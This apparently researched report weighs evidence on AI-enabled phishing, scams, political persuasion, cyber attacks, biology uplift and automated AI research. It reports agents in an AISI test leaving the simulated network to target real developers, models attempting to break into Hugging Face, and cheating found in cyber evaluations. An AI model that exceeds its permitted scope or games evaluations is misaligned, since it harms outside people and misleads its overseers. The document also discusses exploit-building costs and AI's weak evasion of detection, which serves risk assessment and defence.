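The paper concludes that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this figure compares different groups of people. Only employees with public information online could get a personalised email, whereas most of the generic emails went to employees without any. About 600 employees with public information got a generic email, and the click rate was roughly 5% for the human version and 7% for the AI version. Compared with this group, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

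The human-written emails did far better than the AI's. One senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all of them, so their 24% rate may not hold for other writers. With only 100 emails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%. The AI emails came from small open models that an attacker could run privately, and stronger models would probably do better. The university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, which presumably lowered all the rates.

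Each AI email cost less than $0.03, so a click cost about $0.29. If the human writer earned $30 an hour, each email would cost $3.50 and each click about $14, for a human-relative cost of about 50. Human-written emails are still useful when targets are scarce. Among 4,000 possible targets, the AI would get about 415 clicks for $120 and the person about 970 for $14,000. The extra clicks cost about $25 each, which is worth paying if a victim is valuable enough. Cheap personalisation is likely to bring tailored attacks to people who were previously not worth researching, while skilled humans continue to write to the richest targets, at least until models match them.

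More personal detail doesn't always make phishing emails more effective. Employees with the most public information clicked on only about 6% of the AI's personalised emails, half the rate of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer emails when given long profiles, though these employees may also be warier. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of workplace detail. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers may not match what they would do at work.

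### Scams that rely on conversation

Many frauds need a conversation before the victim hands over anything. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI by having it phone 240 people, each playing the part of a company secretary. The AI got 124 of them to reveal sensitive (but fake) information. In the first of four rounds, when participants were told only to act professionally, 46 of 60 revealed information. In the fourth round, 20 of 60 did.

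In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a relationship over a long period and then steers the victim to a fraudulent investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that these operations still depend on trafficked or coerced workers, each of whom manages dozens of conversations at once. In a seven-day experiment described in the paper, 46% of participants did what an AI chat partner asked, compared with 18% for human operators, and participants also trusted the AI more. Chatting with strangers in a study is very different from handing over one's savings, but the result suggests that AI could take over the most labour-intensive part of the scam. The scam takes a person weeks, but each message takes only about a minute, and with AI a gang could run as many conversations as it can pay for.

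### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect of a conversation is the difference in average final rating between people the model tried to persuade and a control group. This effect ranged from 8.6 to 11.8 points for different versions of GPT-4o. Conversations averaged nine minutes and were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

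Those experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of studies that included them, with 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

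| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They didn't improve significantly.

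Earlier evidence was much less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear overall difference between models and people, although results varied widely between studies. It suggests that differences in how interactive the exchanges were may explain some of the variation. The 2026 study is better evidence about text conversations because it used newer models, long conversations and a strategy that had already worked well, and tested them against stronger opponents. It doesn't show that a single AI-written post or leaflet is more persuasive than a human one.

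### What makes a model persuasive

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from the amount it writes. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's ability to repeat short tasks quickly is thus an advantage within a single conversation as well as across thousands of them.

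In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, so a group doesn't need the best model, or its developer's permission, to reach that level. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power in training added only 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the person added 0.4. Personalisation matters more in phishing, presumably because an email has to look relevant before anyone acts on it, whereas a chatbot can adapt during a conversation.

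Persuasive models were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to make models more persuasive, because telling another model to make things up did not increase its effect on people. People also can't reliably spot falsehoods. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether people felt that their partner had lied.

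Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and focusing on facts was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them. The gains were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so such a model would be more useful for mobilising sympathisers than for converting opponents.

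Most of the effect on attitudes fades. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, participants in the study with the debaters rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level not distinguishable from zero. In the same study, AI raised donations to charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Anyone who wants to change public opinion for long would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly.

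### The price of an audience

All these participants were paid. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of finding people who will talk to a political chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations at $3.68 each, of which the AI accounted for about 5 cents. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, as their survey experiments suggested, each persuaded voter costs $74. A free model would reduce that only to $73.

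Paying people to chat lowered the cost to between $48 and $53, but few people took part. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 had a conversation and wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 voters.

Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes chatbots look cheaper. That figure assumes that an advertisement has only 1% of the effect in real life that it has in a survey, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The experts' median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of the cost by chatbot. The study is therefore stronger evidence that most of the cost of persuasion comes from getting people's attention than that AI has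 made persuasion cheaper.

Some political scientists expect attention to remain the main obstacle to persuasion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that however much AI content there is, most people will still consume little political news, and it will stay hard to change many people's opinions for long. This argument is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls a chatbot's training and instructions already has its users' attention.

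Fraud can also succeed with far less attention than an election campaign needs. A scammer may find plenty of victims even if fewer than 1% of people respond, a rate at which a campaign would fail.

### Losses so far

The FBI's 2025 report on online crime was the first to count victims' complaints that mention AI. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* reports 22,364 such complaints, or 2.2% of about one million, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of $20.9 billion. Chowdhury's *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (2026) attributes most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, to investment scams. Investment fraud of all kinds cost $8.6 billion, according to the FBI.

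SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum. Victims often can't tell that AI wrote a message, and many never report the fraud. But the figure could also overstate the harm AI caused. Some of these scams would have worked without AI, and a complaint may mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI investment product.

Total reported losses rose 26% from 2024, or by about $4.3 billion. Even if all the AI-related losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The rest has other causes or involves AI that nobody noticed. These complaints can't show how fast AI fraud is growing because there is no comparable AI figure for 2024. It is also unclear whether phishing is becoming more targeted, since, as Francia and colleagues point out, industry reports measure it in different ways.

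Forecasts based on costs are more dramatic. Heiding and colleagues calculated in 2024 that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when there are many targets. Neither reported losses nor Edelman's polls on cyber incidents show a jump near that size.

### What still limits the volume of fraud

Neither money nor computing power seems to limit scale here, because the text costs so little, but the messages still have to reach their recipients. When Heiding and colleagues tested ordinary spam for their control group, many email programs blocked it, often because it contained wording or links that people had already reported. Emails that differ for every recipient are harder to catch this way. Czybik and colleagues had the university's filter let their emails through during the trial, but when they ran 3,949 of them through it, it flagged one. They note that many of the emails shared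 sender names, which would have given the campaign away once defenders knew what to look for. Sending more messages from the same accounts gives defenders more chances to notice, so large campaigns are still easier to stop than small ones.

The criminals then have to collect the money. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports $311.8 million in losses to gold courier scams, which need someone to pick up the gold, something a chatbot can't do. Cryptocurrency avoids much of this difficulty because victims can send it directly. The same article reports $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency schemes run by gangs that use forced labour. If AI replaces those workers, little physical work may remain. The evidence doesn't show how often difficulty moving money keeps a gang from growing.

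Defenders can use the same models. In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for filtering everyday mail.

Czybik and colleagues put more weight on limiting the damage after someone clicks, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting what each account can reach. If such measures meant that only one click in 100 led to a successful attack, AI's cost of 29 cents per click would become $29 per successful attack. The human expert's cost would also rise 100-fold, to about $1,400. AI would still be cheaper, but many of the small thefts it had made worthwhile would no longer be profitable.

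## Cyber attacks: fast progress where success is easy to check

A click on a phishing link may get an attacker into one employee's account. Taking over the company's network from there requires technical skill, which used to be scarce. The attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do things the owner didn't intend. The attacker then needs an exploit, a program or method that takes advantage of the flaw, and must also move between machines, avoid notice, and turn the access into money or damage. AI has become very good at some of these steps but barely improved at others.

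### Why searching for flaws suits AI

Much of this work gives an agent clear feedback, such as whether a program crashed or an exploit gave control of the machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic relied on this feedback when it tested the model. An agent reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to find out, and tries again. For errors in how a program uses memory, a standard tool can confirm whether the flaw is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 such flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and all were real. Because checking is this easy, failed attempts waste only computing power.

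The search for flaws is also easy to divide among agents. Anthropic gave each agent a different file, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. In one test, Mythos Preview made a single attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Few experts would spend weeks rereading old files that someone has presumably already checked, but agents can read nearly all of them.

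Other flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, are harder to confirm because they don't cause a crash. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used several models to look for flaws in its own research platform. Reviewing the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. AISI's most experienced engineers spent so long sorting through them that the review became the most labour-intensive method.

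### What a flaw costs to find and exploit

Anthropic and AISI have published the cost of several searches:

| Work | Cost of running the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw |
| Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Several important flaws, including a 16-year-old one |
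| One exploit for Linux, built from already published flaws | Under $2,000 | Full control of the machine for an ordinary user |
| Search of AISI's cloud platform | Under £150 | A five-step route to other users' data |

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average finding cost at most $500.

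Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 published Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. If every attempt had cost $2,000, each success would have cost less than $4,000. By their account, a skilled researcher used to need days to weeks for such a job, and two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $12,000. The human-relative cost is then about 3, far below the figure of about 50 for phishing clicks. (The $2,000 exploit was one of two that Anthropic chose to show off the model's ability, so typical ones were probably cheaper.)

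The larger change may be that people without security expertise can now obtain exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. AI now does the expert work in this part of an attack, which can increase the number of possible attackers much more than the cost saving suggests.

### AISI's cyber time horizon

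AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons from self-contained tasks such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking into a web application. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, although a higher cap gives the newest models much longer horizons. Under this cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

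In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, working with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

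Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded AISI's trend, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. AISI can't yet tell whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Cheating may also have inflated some scores, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

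### Two simulated networks

Short tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert 20 hours. Another network, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control systems. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

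In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to take over the whole company network. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the result is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment. A later version of the model completed the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten.

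With only ten attempts, six successes could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the later version may not be twice as reliable as the first. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The networks were much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The agent started with access to the network, and AISI had built in a route to full control. The networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize the agent for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside.

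Detection by defenders could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. If each of the 32 steps carried a 3% risk that defenders would spot the agent and remove it, the agent would have a 38% chance (0.97³²) of avoiding removal throughout. An agent that succeeds in 60% of undefended runs would then succeed in about 23%. With a 10% risk per step, it would succeed in about 2%. Both risk figures are invented for illustration. AISI said in April that it would test models on networks with monitoring and real-time incident response, but it had posted no results from such a network on its blog by late November 2026.

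### Staying unnoticed and getting paid

The best comparison of separate steps comes from the security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates on 22 short challenges:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
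| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The percentages are imprecise because there were so few challenges, but evasion hardly improved while the other skills reached the top of the scale. One plausible reason is that an intruder gets little feedback on stealth. The system may look the same whether nobody has noticed the intrusion or a defender is quietly watching it.

Irregular also set 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the predictions didn't fully match what is difficult for AI. It also failed against fully hardened targets.

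Carlini and colleagues also saw defences work in Linux. Mythos Preview found several flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any of them into a working exploit, because Linux has several layers of protection. The researchers expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since agents get through tedious work quickly, but defences that block a step should remain useful.

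Of AISI's published tests, the one on its own platform comes closest to testing a defended network. It used a separate copy of the platform with the same defences as the live one. An agent that started with an ordinary researcher's access found the five-step route in the table. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. How well an AI attacker stays hidden therefore depends a good deal on which alerting system the defender has installed.

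These tests end when the agent gains control or reaches the data, so they don't measure whether AI can turn access into money. A criminal still has to sell the data, collect a ransom or move funds past a bank's checks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls, but the bank, with help from Mythos Preview, stopped the fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

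### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks still mostly involve people. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year added AI to existing methods. Similarly, AI seldom acted alone in the list of incidents mentioned earlier.

In two incidents in 2026, agents attacked real targets and people stopped them. In July, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. In the other incident, agents in an AISI test went beyond the simulated network and targeted real software developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a developer rejected malicious code an agent had submitted,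 and that AISI found no resulting harm.

Attackers have not exploited AI-discovered flaws unusually often either. VulnCheck (2026), which tracks attacks on known flaws, confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. This is weak evidence about attackers' own use of AI, because published flaws come mostly from people who report what they find, and a criminal who found one with AI would keep it secret.

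Attackers seem to be getting faster. The average time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck figures reported by CyberScoop (2026). AI is an obvious possible cause, but the figures don't show how much of the drop it explains.

### Repair is slower than discovery

Defenders can use the same cheap search to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But most organisations can't repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for its search of open-source software:

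| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without outside review. Human review now limits how fast flaws can be disclosed, so cheaper searches would only lengthen the queue for review. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

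Critics doubt some of Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws both Claude and the maintainers assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger when the company claimed 421 on its dashboard. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The outside firms' reviews are good evidence that most of the flaws are real, but the headline counts of serious ones are probably too high.

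Even a finished fix takes time to reach users. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to install fixes, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. They had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. Mythos Preview built its $2,000 Linux exploit in under a day, starting from public information about flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. An attacker with a similar model could therefore have about six weeks to use an exploit against a typical organisation. Organisations also have more fixes to install. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, three times the previous record, set in June.

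### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, got access through Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers had similar models.

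*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits worried Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Finding a flaw helps whoever wants to fix it, whereas a working exploit mainly helps attackers, though it also shows maintainers that the flaw is serious. In May, Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, is still available only by invitation, and the public version, Fable 5, has additional safety filters.

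The restriction had less effect than it would have if Anthropic had been far ahead of other developers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results partly support the sceptics. GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on the short tasks, but only Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's company network. Testers switched off safeguards that an attacker using the public versions would have to get past.

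### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who uses an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated networks. AISI has few of these networks, so it considers the second result weaker evidence.

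Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

The lag varies by skill. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed the company network in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. If each run cost $46, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, a completed attack would cost about $460 at that success rate, compared with $3,000 for 20 hours of expert work at $150 an hour. On a defended network, though, the nine failed attempts might expose the attacker.

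Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. The two institutes gave it 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found no verified successes on its challenges with real systems.

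If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that the lag it measured may not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, and Kimi K3's results in July suggest that open-weight models were furthest behind at building exploits. By November, however, an open-weight model was building the $1,000 browser exploits mentioned earlier, and maintainers had not yet fixed most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

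## Long projects with weak steps: biological weapons and automated AI research

A cyber attack can take place entirely on computers, sometimes within days. Developing a biological weapon or a new AI model takes much longer and requires many kinds of work, some of which AI still does badly. AI developers treat both as serious risks in their safety policies. How serious they are now depends largely on whether the steps AI does badly stop the project or only slow it down, and on whether the people involved can do those steps themselves.

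### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures how well experts and models troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a METR note (2026). Models have also beaten experts on tests of biological knowledge and experiment planning.

These results raised the fear that a model could guide an untrained person through dangerous work, but the tests don't require anyone to do that work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working at a computer, used eight sets of biology questions and tasks, including the virology test. Five were multiple choice, one required short answers, and two involved longer work with software, but none involved a laboratory.

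### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public test of what novices can do in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

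The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The developers' filters against dangerous biology questions were off. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

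| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Estimated success on a typical task | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

The first row is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. Active Site had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

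The typical-task estimate, which uses data from all five tasks in the trial, gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than the planned comparison. Other results also point to a modest benefit. More of the AI group reached each stage in 21 of the 22 steps Active Site tracked, and AI users completed the cell-growing task about six days earlier.

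Growing cells wasn't the main obstacle, though. About 42 of the 76 people in the internet-only group managed it, but only five completed all three core tasks. If all 76 had grown their cells and then completed the remaining tasks at the same rate, about nine (12%) would have finished. Even perfect help with growing cells would therefore have left most novices unable to complete the work.

### Why good answers didn't produce good laboratory work

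An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and described it in the right technical terms. A novice at the bench has to do both, then decide whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason test scores might overstate how much AI helps beginners.

Some of the skills are also hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants could upload photographs to the models, but 40% of the AI group never did. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells, so asking more questions may not help.

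The models also made mistakes in work that needs no manual skill, often giving wrong DNA sequences or recommending unsuitable materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Newer models have probably improved more at this kind of work than at teaching someone how to handle cells, because a computer can check a sequence.

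The benefit could be larger today, because the models in the trial are now more than a year old and people have had more practice with AI since then. But Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project, so someone starting from nothing would face more obstacles. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could enable.

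### Skilled teams and rare successes

The trial provides little evidence about people who already know how to work in a laboratory. They can do the physical steps, ask precise questions and reject bad answers. If they lack knowledge from a neighbouring field, a model's written advice might supply it.

An invented project with five steps shows how much this matters:

| Who attempts it | Success rate on each step without AI | With AI | Whole project without AI | With AI |
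|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% on all five | 43% on all five | 0.24% | 1.5% |
| Skilled team | 90% on four, 10% on one | 90% on four, 50% on one | 6.6% | 33% |

AI multiplies the chance of success by five or six in both cases, but it adds about one percentage point for the novice and 26 for the skilled team. A trial that measured only the ratio would not show this difference, and one that recruited only novices would not measure the effect on more capable attackers. But there are far more novices than experts, so even a small chance of success for each could matter if many tried.

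For fraud, an occasional success among thousands of attempts means a small loss. With a disease that spreads from person to person, one success could be a catastrophe. If n independent attempts each have a chance p of success, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there were fifty attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The risk of at least one success would be about 5%. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, that risk would rise to about 18%, even though each attempt would still have a 99.8% chance of failing. These figures are invented, and the true number of attempts is unknown.

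Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* tried to connect the trial to real outbreaks. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI. The completed trial's upper estimate for a typical task was well below that, at 2.6-fold, but it applies only to novices using mid-2025 models. The forecasters had also expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks, far above the actual rates.

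### What agents do inside OpenAI

AI research needs very little manual work, and the companies doing it have many experts who can take over when an agent fails. The main fear is that AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can test and control it. OpenAI says in its September 2026 report *Research acceleration* that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

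A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks for its researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Work given to agents | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
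| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | n/a | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | n/a | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from people learning which tasks to hand over. The rates also cover only delegated work, so they probably leave out much of what agents do worst.

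Agents do worse on serving code (code that runs models for users) than on monitoring, which limits how much they can speed up a project that needs both. If a project consists of equal hours of each and people do whatever the agents fail to do, people are left with 48% of the hours, so the same staff can complete about 2.1 times as many projects. Perfect performance on monitoring would raise this only to 2.7 times, while perfect performance on serving code would raise it to 9.5. The calculation ignores the time people spend checking agents' work and finding their failures.

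The limiting step has already moved in some parts of OpenAI. Agents are good at fixing problems with the company's research software, and one team no longer holds sessions to help colleagues with such problems. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced in August, and a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding months. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

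How long agents run is a poor guide to how much they add. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If an agent's workday were worth a person's, every researcher would be doing the work of almost seven. But when OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. If output is proportional to staff, that implies agents make a team only about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have misjudged their own productivity.

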